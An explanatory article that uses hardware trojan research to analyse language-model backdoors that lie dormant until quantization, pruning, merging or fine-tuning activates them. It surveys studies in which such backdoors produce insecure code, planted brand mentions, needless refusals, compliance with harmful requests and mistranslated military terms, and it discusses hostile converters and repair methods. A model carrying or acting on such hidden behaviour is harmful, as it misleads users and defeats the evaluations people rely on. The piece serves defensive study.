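# What hardware trojan research teaches about model backdoors triggered by deployment transformations

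## Chips and models: what is checked and what finally runs

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's design or manufacture. An attacker adds, removes or alters a small part of the circuit, and the chip works as its buyer expects until a particular condition arises. Then it may leak a secret key, let an intruder in or shut down. Engineers have studied such changes since the mid-2000s, mostly because the firms that design chips rarely manufacture them. Even if the approved design is sound, the chip that comes back from the factory can differ from it.

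Neural networks have a similar gap between what is checked and what runs. A developer tests and publishes a model, but the people who download it often modify it before running it. They may compress it to fit their hardware, merge it with other models, train it further or compile it for a particular processor. Researchers have built models that behave well as published and misbehave only after such a change. Chip security researchers have worked on a similar problem for about twenty years, long enough to show which defences held up, and their experience is useful to know before developing defences for models.

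### From written design to finished chip

A digital chip starts out as text that engineers write in a hardware description language. At register-transfer level (RTL), this text specifies which values the chip stores and how they change with each tick of its clock. Most teams write only part of it themselves and buy the rest from other companies as ready-made blocks, called intellectual property (IP) cores, which they connect to their own work.

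Software then converts the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The gates come from a library of standard cells, which are small circuits predesigned for a given manufacturing process. Other software places the cells on the chip's surface and routes the wires, producing the layout, a drawing of every layer. Up to this point the chip is only data. The design house then sends the layout file to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. The foundry turns the layout into masks, the stencils for each layer, and uses them to pattern silicon wafers. The chips are then cut from the wafers, packaged, tested and shipped, sometimes by a different company at each step.

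*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) explains that a design house without its own factory has to trust that the layout file arrived unaltered and that the foundry followed it exactly. In the paper's threat model, an outsider who intercepts the file or a single foundry employee with access to it could carry out the attack without controlling the factory. The whole change could be swapping one standard cell for another from the same library. Once the chip is made, no software update can remove the change.

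The foundry is one of seven routes for inserting a trojan that the survey *Ten years of hardware Trojans* covers. The others are the design house's own staff, IP vendors, design software, testing, distribution and, as a separate case, the field-programmable gate array. In an earlier survey, *A Survey of Hardware Trojan Taxonomy and Detection* (2010), Tehranipoor and Koushanfar treated commercial design software as trustworthy. They distrusted bought-in blocks and cell libraries, thought the foundry might deserve distrust too, and trusted the final test only if the customer ran it in its own centre. The disagreement over design software matters because these programs are chip-making's closest equivalent to the tools that compress or compile a model. Both kinds of tool turn something that somebody may have checked into a new object that still needs checking.

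A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip that gets its function after manufacture. Its silicon holds a grid of generic logic blocks and switchable wires, and a file called a bitstream sets what each block computes and how the blocks connect, so loading a different bitstream changes what the chip does. A trojan can therefore sit in the silicon or in the bitstream. Customers have trouble ruling out a trojan in the silicon, a problem that *Trojan-Free FPGA Hardware* (Waltoft-Olsen, Øverlier and Dyrkolbotn, 2025) raises for critical infrastructure. The FPGA is the chip most like a neural network, because in both cases a file determines what general-purpose hardware does.

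A trojan typically has a trigger, which is the condition that switches the malicious behaviour on, and a payload, which is what the trojan then does. *CITADEL* (2026), a paper on inserting test trojans with the help of language models, describes the trigger as a rare condition, which keeps the trojan hidden during normal use. The trigger might be an unusual input, a counter reaching a set value or a certain temperature. The two parts take up very little space. King and colleagues modified an open-source processor so that an intruder could log in with full privileges and no password, and Tehranipoor and Koushanfar put the added logic at less than 1%.

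Ordinary factory tests are poor at finding such trojans. They look for manufacturing faults, such as a wire stuck at one value, and engineers derive them from the netlist of the intended circuit, which does not include gates that an attacker added later. According to the same survey, even a test that covers every manufacturing fault guarantees nothing about trojans.

### Where the concern came from

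Concern about hardware trojans began in the military, and its founding document is the Defense Science Board's *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005). The board, a federal committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, found that most leading-edge foundries were abroad and under foreign control, with IBM and possibly Texas Instruments as the exceptions. Cheaper capital and foreign subsidies had helped draw them abroad. The Defense Department had little influence as a customer because it used only 1 to 2% of the world's integrated circuits, by the board's rough estimate.

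The board listed among the consequences the chance that "Trojan horses" would turn up in chips bound for military equipment. With the methods then available, it said, nobody could add trust to a chip after fabrication, and neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering (taking a chip apart to recover its circuit) could reliably detect a compromised part. Its argument was that manufacture had moved to places where an adversary could interfere, whether or not one had.

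*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, traces the first public discussion of hardware trojans to the Defense Department in that same year. Five years later, Tehranipoor and Koushanfar wrote that customers had only two options. They could make the entire manufacturing chain trustworthy, which the two researchers thought prohibitively expensive, or verify the chips when they came back. The Defense Department was already paying for a limited version of a trustworthy chain through contracts with trusted foundries. Much of the academic work has focused on verification.

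### From training to the running model

A model takes a shorter route to its users than a chip does, though nearly as many people may handle it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) divides a language model into weights, which are large tables of numbers, and the code that turns those numbers into answers. The developer sets the weights by training the model on a large body of data, then evaluates the result and releases it. For an open-weight model, release means posting the files to a public site such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download them. The model as released is the source model.

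A deployment transformation is any change that someone makes to a finished model before use, and different users make different changes. Quantization rounds the weights to a coarse grid so that each one takes fewer bits to store. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts the file to roughly a quarter of its size, which can let a model that would otherwise need a server fit on a laptop. Pruning deletes weights, or whole groups of them, that seem to contribute little. Merging turns two or more models into one, in the simplest case by averaging their weights, in the hope that the result will have the skills of each.

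Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Many users fine-tune with an adapter, a small set of added weights that they train while leaving the original weights unchanged. Anyone can later attach the adapter to the model or merge it into the original weights. Compilation translates the model's operations into instructions for a particular processor, often regrouping the arithmetic to make it faster. Because computers round at each step, regrouping can change the results very slightly.

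The deployed model is the final version, in the exact form that serves users. It may have gone through several transformations, and a stranger may have quantized or merged it before it was downloaded. People expect quantization, pruning and compilation to leave behaviour almost unchanged, so a large difference between the source and deployed models is a warning sign. Fine-tuning and merging are meant to change behaviour, so a difference after either one is not a warning sign by itself. The comparison is easier for chip designers, because a layout should compute exactly what its RTL specifies.

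A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a network by someone who controlled its training or weights. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues) describes a backdoored model as one conditioned to respond in a particular way when a trigger appears in the prompt, for instance by complying with harmful requests it would usually refuse. Trigger and payload mean the same here as they do for chips. Microsoft distinguishes backdoors from malware, which is malicious code in the model's files or software that ordinary security scanners are built to find. A backdoor can be present in the weights alone, with no change to the code.

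An attacker can plant a backdoor during training or by tampering with the finished weights. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026), the people able to tamper include insiders, attackers who have stolen an account or got into a build pipeline, and anyone who publishes a modified model on a public hub. A transformation-triggered backdoor is a special case that is inactive in the source model and becomes active after a deployment transformation. In the simplest version, the user unknowingly activates the backdoor by compressing the model.

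Researchers measure backdoors by attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the planted behaviour appears. This rate means little without a second rate for cases that lack the trigger. In the Microsoft work that The Hacker News reported, one altered model produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of the test sessions that contained the trigger, and in none of the trigger-free sessions that the team checked. Both rates measure only the model's output, not whether a complete attack would succeed. For a backdoor triggered by a transformation, the relevant comparison is between the rates before and after the transformation.

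Users decide how much to check a model before running it. Tanveer (2026) observes in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that they can deploy the supplied weights without inspecting how they behave. Hughes and colleagues argue that auditors should expect to work without the training data, because an attacker may have deleted the incriminating samples or because the auditor may belong to a different organisation from the developer. Auditors can then examine only the weights and how the model behaves when run.

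### What has turned up outside laboratories

Nobody seems to have publicly confirmed a trojan in the silicon of a commercial chip. The best-known candidate dates from the early 2010s, when a research team reported a backdoor in a widely used military-grade FPGA. The manufacturer disputed the finding, and it remains contested.

Investigators do report serious problems in hardware on sale, but these tend not to be hidden circuits that wait for a trigger. Tom's Hardware's *Security researchers find surveillance implants in Chinese-made routers sold worldwide* describes three implants, all in firmware, the software stored on a device to run it. For machines that run AI, Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, points to memory exploits on graphics processors, ways around server firmware protections, and counterfeit chips.

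Researchers made almost all of the trojans in the research literature. Puschner and colleagues tested their detection method on emulated trojans, 40 altered cells out of about 3.4 million across four chips. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* quotes a researcher, Hicks, whose laboratory has built trojans that need a different set of events to trigger them on each system, so someone trying to reproduce the misbehaviour on a second machine would see nothing. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, point out that the public test collections are hand-crafted and much smaller than industrial designs. When they generated larger examples, representative machine-learning detectors failed to find the trojans. A good detection rate in this field therefore shows only that a method finds trojans researchers thought of, often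 in circuits smaller than industrial ones.

Real cases of malicious models exist, but they differ from the backdoors described above. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, attackers hid a Windows remote-access program at the end of the model file. They later altered the chat template, the text pattern that wraps each prompt, so that the model would print the command to unpack the program. Because the attack relied on the file and its template, the attackers did not need to train the network to behave maliciously.

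As far as public evidence shows, backdoors in model weights have appeared only in demonstrations. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* states that the risk has "already happened in the wild", but its example is PoisonGPT, a model that spread false information and that its makers uploaded to a public hub as a demonstration. Microsoft has not seen attackers use its weight-editing technique. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) describes another demonstration, by the security firm CertiK, of a backdoor that activates only on particular hardware.

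One possible explanation for the lack of confirmed cases is that attackers prefer firmware and malicious files, which are cheaper and evidently work. Another is that tampering with chip circuits or model weights exists but nobody has looked hard enough to find it. Taking a chip apart usually destroys it, so a customer can inspect only a few from each batch, and a malware scanner will not detect a behaviour stored in weights. The evidence does not show which explanation is right, and the lack of confirmed cases is less reassuring than it would be for a threat that is easy to detect.

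Defenders in both fields are in much the same position. A design house verifies its netlist and a company evaluates its source model, but what finally runs is the fabricated chip or the quantized model. Some of what they learned may still hold after fabrication or quantization and some may not, so they need to work out which checks still count.

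## What has been shown about backdoors that appear after a transformation

A check on a source model applies to the deployed model only if the transformation preserves what the check measured. Quantization may not preserve it, and since 2021 researchers have built models with backdoors that appear after quantization. They later found the same problem with pruning, merging and fine-tuning.

### Why a test of the source model is not enough

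Suppose a quantizer rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of 0.25. Every weight between 0.125 and 0.375 becomes 0.25, so nobody looking at the compressed file can tell whether a weight was originally 0.31 or 0.37. Such a mapping is called many-to-one.

A toy model with only that one weight multiplies its input by the weight and outputs "yes" if the result is above 0.35, and "no" otherwise. Given the input 1, the version with weight 0.31 outputs "no" and the version with weight 0.37 outputs "yes". Quantization changes both weights to 0.25, so both versions then output "no". A tester who examined the 0.37 version before quantization would have recorded a "yes" for an input where the deployed model outputs "no".

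A language model has billions of weights, and each one has an interval of this kind. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) describe all the source models that share one quantized form as a box with one dimension per weight. They prove that two models in the same box can behave differently at full precision, meaning with the released weights before rounding. In symbols, there are weight settings W₁ and W₂ for which Q(W₁) = Q(W₂), where Q is the quantizer, but the two models compute different functions.

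The proof uses one input and one weight that influences the model's scores for that input. Moving the weight slightly within its interval, with all other weights fixed, changes the scores because they depend continuously on the weight, but the quantized model does not change. If the unquantized model was nearly undecided between two answers, the move can also change which one it gives.

This theorem guarantees only that the source and deployed models differ on some input. The difference may be small and harmless, and quantization without an attacker changes some answers too. Still, the theorem means we can't infer that the deployed model would pass a test because the source model passed it. Only experiments can show how large a difference someone could build on purpose.

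A small enough change to the weights cannot alter a confident answer. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) derives how small the change must be. Let m be the model's margin on an input, meaning its score for the right answer minus its score for the runner-up. Let d be the total distance that compression moves the weights, and let L be a cap on how fast the scores can change as the weights move. If √2 × L × d is less than m, the answer on that input stays the same, so the compression provably cannot activate a hidden behaviour there.

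However, the guarantee covers one input at a time, so a tester can calculate the margin for inputs in a test set but not for a trigger that only the attacker knows. Evans and Tanner also derive an exact formula, but only for changes to a single layer. The bound for changes to the whole network at once is looser.

Pruning discards information much as rounding does. If two models differ only in weights that the pruning method deletes and otherwise ignores, they become identical. Merging and fine-tuning create a different difficulty. Merging adds a second model and fine-tuning adds a new dataset, neither of which the tester of the source model saw, so one source model can lead to any number of deployed models.

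### The first demonstrations, 2021 to 2024

The early experiments used image classifiers. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues, 2021) used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The trigger was a white square in the corner of the picture, and the payload was a label the attacker chose. At full precision, the square produced that label on 9 to 29% of test pictures, depending on the network. After quantization to 4 bits, it did so on 96 to 100%.

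Two of the three networks had success rates of about 10%, which is chance level with ten classes, so they looked clean even to someone who knew the trigger. The third looked slightly suspicious at 29%. Its rate rose only to 31% with 8-bit quantization but jumped to 96% at 4 bits, so testing the 8-bit version would have revealed little about the 4-bit one.

Hong and colleagues also built networks that failed after quantization without any square in the picture. One classified 93% of pictures correctly at full precision but 10% at 8 bits, a drop its owner would soon notice. A clean copy of the same network lost no accuracy at 8 bits. Another network failed less obviously. After 8-bit quantization, it kept its accuracy on nine classes but got every picture in the tenth wrong.

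Those experiments used research code, but Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, got a similar result with Google's TensorFlow Lite and Facebook's PyTorch Mobile, which companies use to put models on phones and small devices. The trigger did not work on the researchers' image classifiers at full precision, but it worked almost every time after the models were converted to 8-bit numbers.

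Ma and colleagues ran four well-known backdoor detectors on the full-precision models, and none found anything. Two of the four also missed the backdoor in the converted models, where it was fully active, so running a detector on the deployed model does not guarantee that it will find a backdoor. The team reported the problem to Google, whose engineers confirmed that adjusting TensorFlow Lite would not fix it. The problem comes from quantizing a model after training, whichever program does it.

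Work on language models followed in 2024, when Egashira, Staab and colleagues showed that simple rounding leaves enough of a gap to hide bad behaviour in one, as they recount in *Mind the Gap* (2025). According to Dardini and colleagues, the 2024 work covered StarCoder, Phi-2 and Gemma-2b. Language models allow a wider choice of payload than image classifiers, which can only give a wrong label. A language model can write insecure code, promote a product or comply with requests it should refuse.

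### GGUF files, pruning and fine-tuning in 2025

People who run models at home tend to download GGUF files, a compressed format used by the popular programs ollama and llama.cpp, rather than models quantized by simple rounding. The most common GGUF quantization schemes adjust the grid for each small block of weights to keep the error low, and this extra complexity might have hindered an attacker. In 2025 Egashira and colleagues tested nine GGUF schemes, from 2 to 6 bits, on Llama 3.1 8B, an open Meta model with 8 billion weights. For each behaviour they studied, a single altered model worked under all nine schemes.

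The clearest case concerns insecure code. At full precision, all of the altered model's code passed a security scanner, compared with 71.5% of the original Llama's. After quantization, only 11 to 44% of the altered model's code passed, depending on the scheme. In another test, the model mentioned McDonald's in under 1% of its answers before quantization and in 24 to 86% afterwards. In a third, it refused under 2% of harmless requests before quantization and 21 to 32% afterwards.

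Someone comparing the two source models on security would therefore have chosen the altered one. Volunteers commonly do the quantizing for GGUF, and the team counted more than 70,000 shared models that used the main GGUF schemes. A volunteer could pass on the behaviour without knowing it was there.

The method worked unevenly with other quantizers. When the team tried two other 4-bit quantizers on a smaller model, both quantized versions wrote a good deal of insecure code, but the rate of McDonald's mentions stayed near 1%, compared with 40% under GGUF.

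The same group then studied pruning in *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025), using the three pruning methods built into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. In the three models in the main results, the planted behaviours appeared in at most 9.3% of cases before pruning and in 4.7% to 99.5% of cases afterwards.

How often these backdoors work depends largely on how the user prunes the model. A Llama model altered to mention McDonald's after pruning did so in 4.7% of answers under one combination of method and pruning pattern, and in 98.8% under another. The result also depends on the calibration data, which is sample text that some pruning methods run through the model to judge which weights are important. When researchers replaced ordinary encyclopedia text with harmful requests followed by refusals, compliance with harmful requests fell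 from between 36 and 89% to under 4% with SparseGPT, but stayed at 87 to 93% with Wanda.

Pruning also weakens refusals in clean models. The original Llama complied with 7% of harmful requests before pruning and 29% after pruning at one of the harsher settings. A tester who sees a model refuse less often after pruning therefore cannot blame an attacker without knowing how much the same pruning would affect a clean model.

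People often apply more than one transformation to a model. When Egashira and colleagues quantized their pruned models, this did not undo the effect of pruning. Success rates after quantization were 85 to 128% of those before.

Fine-tuning is the least predictable of the triggers, because each user brings different data. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch Your Steps*, released nothing to real users but imitated them, training two altered models on four ordinary public datasets. Before this training the models mentioned McDonald's in 0.3% of answers. Afterwards the rate depended on the dataset:

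| Dataset used for fine-tuning | Llama-3.2-1B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Programming (CodeAlpaca) | 11.3% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics (OpenMathInstruct) | 27.5% | 65.3% |
| Medical questions (PubMedQA) | 48.3% | 43.8% |

Fine-tuning on general instructions trains a model to answer everyday questions normally, which conflicts directly with the planted behaviour. Specialised data doesn't create this conflict, so the behaviour survives, and users may not notice it. Someone who fine-tunes a model on medical questions will probably test it on medical questions and may never see how it answers others.

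Gloaguen and colleagues' figures suggest that the effect is less robust to the user's choices than they claim. With the medical dataset and settings close to a popular library's defaults, the smaller model averaged 43.6% over five runs. Making each training step five times smaller cut the rate to 4.8%, and doubling the step size cut it to 0.6%. Training an adapter instead of all the weights gave 8.8%. The many users who accept the defaults are the most exposed.

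Fine-tuning can also damage a model's safety when nobody has planted anything. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found that entirely harmless training examples could weaken a model's refusals. Gloaguen and colleagues found that after training on programming data, an unaltered Llama model complied with 33% of harmful requests, up from 14%. The altered version rose from 14% to 83%. Most of that increase came from the planted behaviour, but a tester without the clean model for comparison could not have known that.

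### Translation models in August 2026

Dardini and colleagues tested their theory on two models that translate English into Ukrainian. The planted behaviour swapped friend and foe when translating military messages. Neither model made the swap at full precision, but after quantization they made it in 56 to 85% of cases.

Overall translation quality did not reliably reveal the swapped terms. In three of the four quantized versions, the score on a standard 100-point measure fell by roughly 6 points, enough to make a careful buyer look closer. The fourth swapped 85% of the friend-or-foe terms, yet its score fell only from 33.4 to 31.3. The researchers point out that testing the quantized models would have exposed the behaviour in every experiment they ran, which is true if the test checks how the model translates "enemy". With only a general quality score, a buyer could have accepted the fourth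 version and would not have known what was wrong with the others.

A translation model built to misbehave at 8 bits swapped 84% of terms at that precision. Under 4-bit quantizers the attacker had not prepared for, it swapped 46% with one and 5% with each of two others. The second translation model dropped to about 5% under the quantizer that had left the first at 46%. Whether a behaviour appears therefore depends on the model and on how the quantizer's grid is laid out, and the number of bits alone is a poor predictor.

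These results deserve some caution because all the models had roughly a billion weights, the military messages were synthetic, and the team ran each experiment once. Both altered translation models had also lost 5 to 6 points of quality at full precision, which a strict buyer might have noticed.

### Thirteen transformations at once

In all the work so far, the attacker prepared for one family of transformations. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (October 2026) asked whether one source model could misbehave after transformations from several families. They used four open models with up to 8 billion weights and three behaviours: complying with harmful requests, inserting the word "McDonald", and answering in Chinese when the prompt contained a particular phrase. They applied five quantizers, five pruning methods and three merging methods to each of the twelve resulting models,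 for 156 combinations.

In 137 of the 156, the behaviour appeared in at least 20% of test cases. That threshold is meaningful because no company would want an assistant that did any of these things in a fifth of its answers. The highest rate before transformation was 13%, in a model that had scored 11% before anyone altered it.

Activation rates varied widely between transformations. One 4-bit quantizer, the simplest pruning method and the simplest merging method activated the behaviour in at least 89% of cases for all twelve models. Two pruning methods that remove whole layers were much less reliable, with rates from 0 to 95%, and accounted for ten of the 19 combinations that fell short. A merging method called TIES produced the unwanted word in 98% of one model's answers and 1% of another's.

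As far as Zhan and colleagues know, the merging results are new for language models. The second model in each merge was a public one that the team had checked and found safe. With the simplest merging method, two models that each refused most harmful requests combined into one that complied with at least 94% of them, so checking each model before merging would not have been enough to show that the merged model was safe.

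The most useful part of the study for defenders is the tests in which the team varied the user's settings. These tests all used one altered Llama model and the "McDonald" behaviour.

| What the user chose | How often the behaviour appeared |
|---|---|
| Calibration text for the GPTQ quantizer | C4 16%, Dolly 82%, WikiText 94%, Pile 95% |
| Bits per weight with GPTQ | 2 bits 59%, 3 bits 99%, 4 bits 16%, 8 bits 3% |
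| Share of weights deleted by Wanda | 10% of weights 2%, 20% 47%, 30% 98%, 50% 98% |
| Altered model's share of a simple merge | 20% share 100%, 40% 100%, 60% 77%, 80% 61% |

Like some pruning methods, the quantizer GPTQ uses calibration text to decide how to adjust the weights. The four texts in the first row are all ordinary public collections. Two users could quantize the same source model to 4 bits with GPTQ and get behaviour rates of 16% and 95% because one chose C4 and the other chose the Pile. Both would probably describe the result as "Llama, 4-bit GPTQ", so a test report that gives only this description does not identify the tested model.

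A tester also cannot examine only the most heavily compressed version and assume that the others are safer. With GPTQ, the behaviour was more common at 3 bits than at 2, and rare at 4 with the default text. In merges, it became more frequent as the altered model's share shrank. The behaviour is dormant in the altered model itself, so a merge that keeps 80% of that model stays closer to the form in which it behaves well.

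The behaviour also appeared after transformations that the team had not prepared for. Of six further compression methods, five activated it in 96 to 99% of answers and the sixth in 15%. Three of the five use low-rank compression, which replaces large tables of weights with simpler approximations. Evans and Tanner had separately found that this kind of compression could activate hidden behaviour. A list of known dangerous transformations would therefore give limited protection, since a model may also react to unlisted ones.

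Finally, the team fine-tuned the altered Llama on two harmless datasets. On WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles, the unwanted word appeared in 71% of answers after 100 training steps and in 46% after 1,500. On CodeAlpaca, it did not appear at any of the reported steps. The Chinese-answer behaviour followed a similar pattern when the prompt contained its phrase. It appeared in 93% of answers after 100 steps on WikiText, while on CodeAlpaca it rose briefly to 14% and then vanished. Zhan and colleagues do not know why one dataset activates the behaviour and another suppresses it, so a user cannot yet predict from the data alone which effect fine-tuning will have.

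Ordinary benchmarks would have helped only a little in detecting the backdoors. The altered source models in the main results kept on average 91 to 101% of the original models' scores. The largest single drop was in coding, where one Llama version fell from 63 to 48, which might have led a careful buyer to ask why. Among the transformed models the team compared, the altered ones scored at least 98% as high as clean models put through the same transformation.

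### When the input matters as well

In most of these results, quantizing, pruning or fine-tuning the model is enough to make it misbehave on ordinary inputs from ordinary users. This holds for the GGUF, pruning and translation results, the main fine-tuning results, the harmful-request and "McDonald" behaviours in the October study, and the 2021 classifiers that lost their accuracy.

Other backdoors cause misbehaviour only if somebody has transformed the model and the input also contains a trigger. Examples are the white-square classifiers of Hong and colleagues, the phone models of Ma and colleagues and the Chinese-answering models of Zhan and colleagues.

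Testing the deployed model helps a defender more when the transformation alone activates the backdoor. A tester who knows roughly what to look for should then find the behaviour with a modest number of ordinary prompts. If the backdoor also needs a particular input, the deployed model can pass the same test. In 48 of the 52 combinations that involved the Chinese-answer behaviour, prompts without the trigger phrase produced Chinese at most 3% of the time. In the other four, the rates were 10, 18, 28 and 45%, so ordinary prompts sometimes reveal the backdoor, but a defender cannot rely on this.

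Two-condition backdoors also suit a different kind of attacker, one who wants private control over a particular system and would prefer behaviour that stays dormant until a specific phrase appears. Behaviour that every user encounters is useful to someone who wants to embarrass a company or spread insecure code.

### How far the evidence reaches

None of the language models in these experiments had more than about 9 billion weights. The strongest commercial models are far larger, and none of these studies tested whether the effect grows or fades with size. Extrapolating would be risky, because when Li and colleagues ran several fine-tuning attacks under the same conditions, success depended heavily on the model and did not rise or fall steadily with its size. Some attacks that had worked on older models also did little to newer ones. Still, the models people most often compress and run on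 their own machines are small open ones, so the tested sizes are close to those where the danger would be.

Most of the language-model results come from one laboratory at ETH Zurich. The translation study is a partial check, in which a different team built on the Zurich group's 2024 work and reached a similar conclusion with a different kind of model.

Success rates from different papers are also hard to compare. In the October study, an answer to a harmful request counted as a success if another language model judged that it was not a refusal. In the pruning study, the judge had to rate the answer at least 4 out of 5 for harmfulness. An 80% success rate in the October study may therefore describe a less harmful model than the same rate in the pruning study.

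All of these attackers were researchers who could test their work against the transformations they had in mind, but their results were still uneven. The chance of activating a hidden behaviour may be low for any one user with unusual settings. Gloaguen and colleagues argue that this offers little protection overall, because an attacker does not need to reach every user. A popular model can have thousands of users, each choosing their own data and settings, and the attacker needs to publish it only once.

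## The hardware trojan taxonomy applied to models

Chip engineers classify trojans partly to match each kind to the checks that might find it. Their scheme helps show which model backdoors have a close counterpart in hardware, and so which hardware defences are worth considering.

### The axes of the taxonomy

In 2010, Tehranipoor and Koushanfar described trojans by their physical form, what activates them and what they do. Trust-Hub's *Trojan Taxonomy* classifies trojans in a public collection of test circuits along six axes: when someone added the trojan, in what form, what activates it, what it does, where it sits, and physical characteristics such as its size. Other schemes remain in use, and Cyberagentur's *OevIT Vorstudien Los 4 Lieferketten* (2026), a German study of supply chains, lists four.

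The insertion phase is the stage of a chip's life when someone adds the trojan: specification, design, fabrication, testing or assembly. For example, a foundry employee who adds a trojan by altering a mask does so during fabrication.

The level of abstraction is the form of the design that the attacker edits. The levels run from a diagram of modules through RTL, gates and layout to the physical chip, with the design software counted as a separate level. *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits* (Shakya, He and colleagues, 2017) describes a layout-level trojan that widens a single wire to interfere with neighbouring signals.

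The taxonomy's activation category distinguishes trojans that are always on from those that need a trigger, which can come from inside or outside the chip. One of Shakya and colleagues' test trojans, in an Ethernet controller, is triggered by a 16-bit pattern that has a probability of about 6 in 10²³.

A trojan may change what the chip computes, slow it down or otherwise worsen its performance, leak information or deny service. One in a cryptographic processor, for example, might leak the secret key. The fifth axis is the trojan's location, which can be the processor, memory, input and output circuits, power supply or clock wiring. One test trojan narrows the power lines in part of a chip.

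Transformation-triggered backdoors fit some of these five axes better than others:

| Axis | Transformation-triggered backdoor | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of insertion | Usually training or editing before release, sometimes the conversion itself | Well |
| Level of abstraction | Weights of the source model, or of the deployed model if the converter is hostile | Partly, because an altered source model still behaves well |
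| Activation | Quantization, pruning, merging or fine-tuning, sometimes together with an input phrase | Poorly, because the trigger is a step in the supply chain |
| Effect | Planted text, insecure code, needless refusals, harmful answers | Well |
| Location | Spread through the weights | Poorly |

### Activation and location

A chip trojan is triggered by an event that occurs while the chip is running. Most of the backdoors in the previous section are triggered earlier, when someone transforms the model before anyone uses it. Once the user has quantized the model, for example, a chip engineer would call the backdoor "always on".

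Some backdoors need both kinds of trigger. *AGENTQ* (2026) describes one in an agent, a model that operates other software by issuing commands. The agent issues the attacker's chosen command only if the model is quantized and the input contains a particular phrase.

A chip attacker picks a rare trigger because testers cannot try every input. Quantization is common and testers can easily do it, so an attacker who uses it as a trigger relies on them leaving it out. The taxonomy would need another entry under activation to cover triggers that are steps in the supply chain. A close precedent in chips is an FPGA trojan that stays inactive until design software processes the circuit.

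Location is difficult for a different reason. An inspector who takes a chip apart can, in principle, point to the added gates. But a backdoored model normally has the same number of weights as a clean one, and training may have shifted many of them slightly. For the same reason, Trust-Hub's sixth axis, which measures a trojan's size by the number of gates or transistors added or removed, has no obvious counterpart in a model.

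But the change does have some structure. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026), a study of how to repair such models, compared the outputs of the full-precision and quantized versions of each module (one table of weights and the calculation that uses it) on the same input. The differences were larger in backdoored models than in clean ones, and more of the difference lay along a few directions, which are fixed patterns of change across all of a module's outputs.

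In a Llama model with 3 billion weights, restoring the full-precision calculation along only 32 directions per module cut compliance with harmful requests from 85–91% to at most 3.3% across three attacks. A defender can therefore find where the damage is concentrated, but it lies in a set of patterns across many modules rather than in one spot, as it might on a chip's floor plan.

### Hostile designs and hostile converters

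The taxonomy leaves out who might be dishonest, which affects a defender's options most. Shakya and colleagues consider three parties: the vendor of a ready-made circuit block, the firm that develops the chip and the foundry that makes it. A customer may trust or distrust each one, which gives eight combinations, seven of them with at least one distrusted party.

In the foundry threat, the customer trusts the design but not the manufacturer. In the untrusted-block threat, a chip developer trusts its own engineers and the foundry but suspects a block it bought from another company. The block may do something besides its advertised job.

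Most published model backdoors resemble the untrusted block. The attacker publishes a source model, and the user converts it with ordinary software that the attacker has not tampered with. The attacker that Dardini and colleagues describe may know how the quantizer works but cannot alter it or control when or how users apply it. The attackers in the *ReQOR* and *AGENTQ* studies also have no control over deployment.

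Defence research has also concentrated on models from outside suppliers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes a US intelligence research programme that began in 2020. It focused on checking models after training, because many organisations use models from suppliers and can see little or nothing of how they were trained.

Dardini and colleagues distinguish an outsider, who publishes models on a public hub and has to guess at common settings, from an insider at a vendor or integrator, who knows the quantizer in advance. Using an unusual quantizer may therefore protect a user from an outsider, but it helps little against an insider.

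*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attack even closer to the case of the bought circuit block. The attacker supplies only an adapter and changes neither the main model nor the quantization method. The user then attaches the bad adapter to an otherwise sound model, much as a chip developer might connect a bad block to its own circuits.

A malicious converter would correspond to the foundry threat in hardware, and *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) demonstrates one. A compromised quantization tool plants the backdoor while compressing the model, using only the small calibration dataset that the user provides. The source model is unaltered, so auditing it would not reveal the backdoor.

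Sometimes a user has reason to distrust both the model and the hardware it runs on. *HAMLOCK* (2025) describes a model that seems clean and does harm only on hardware that contains a matching trojan. According to Shakya and colleagues, most trusted chip design houses likewise have to rely on both untrusted block vendors and untrusted foundries.

It is hard to say which threat is more likely, but the incentives differ between the two fields. Polian, Becker and Regazzoni argue in *Trojans in Early Design Steps* that a foundry would take an enormous risk by tampering with its customers' chips, because there are few foundries, they cannot quickly move their equipment, and customers could hold them to account fairly easily. The researchers think it more realistic that an intruder would break into a design company's network and replace its software with a malicious version.

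Anonymous accounts on model hubs, and volunteers who quantize other people's models and upload the results, have no factory and little reputation to lose. These volunteers can tamper with a model as a foundry can tamper with a chip, but they have less to deter them. Hostile converters probably deserve more attention than they have received.

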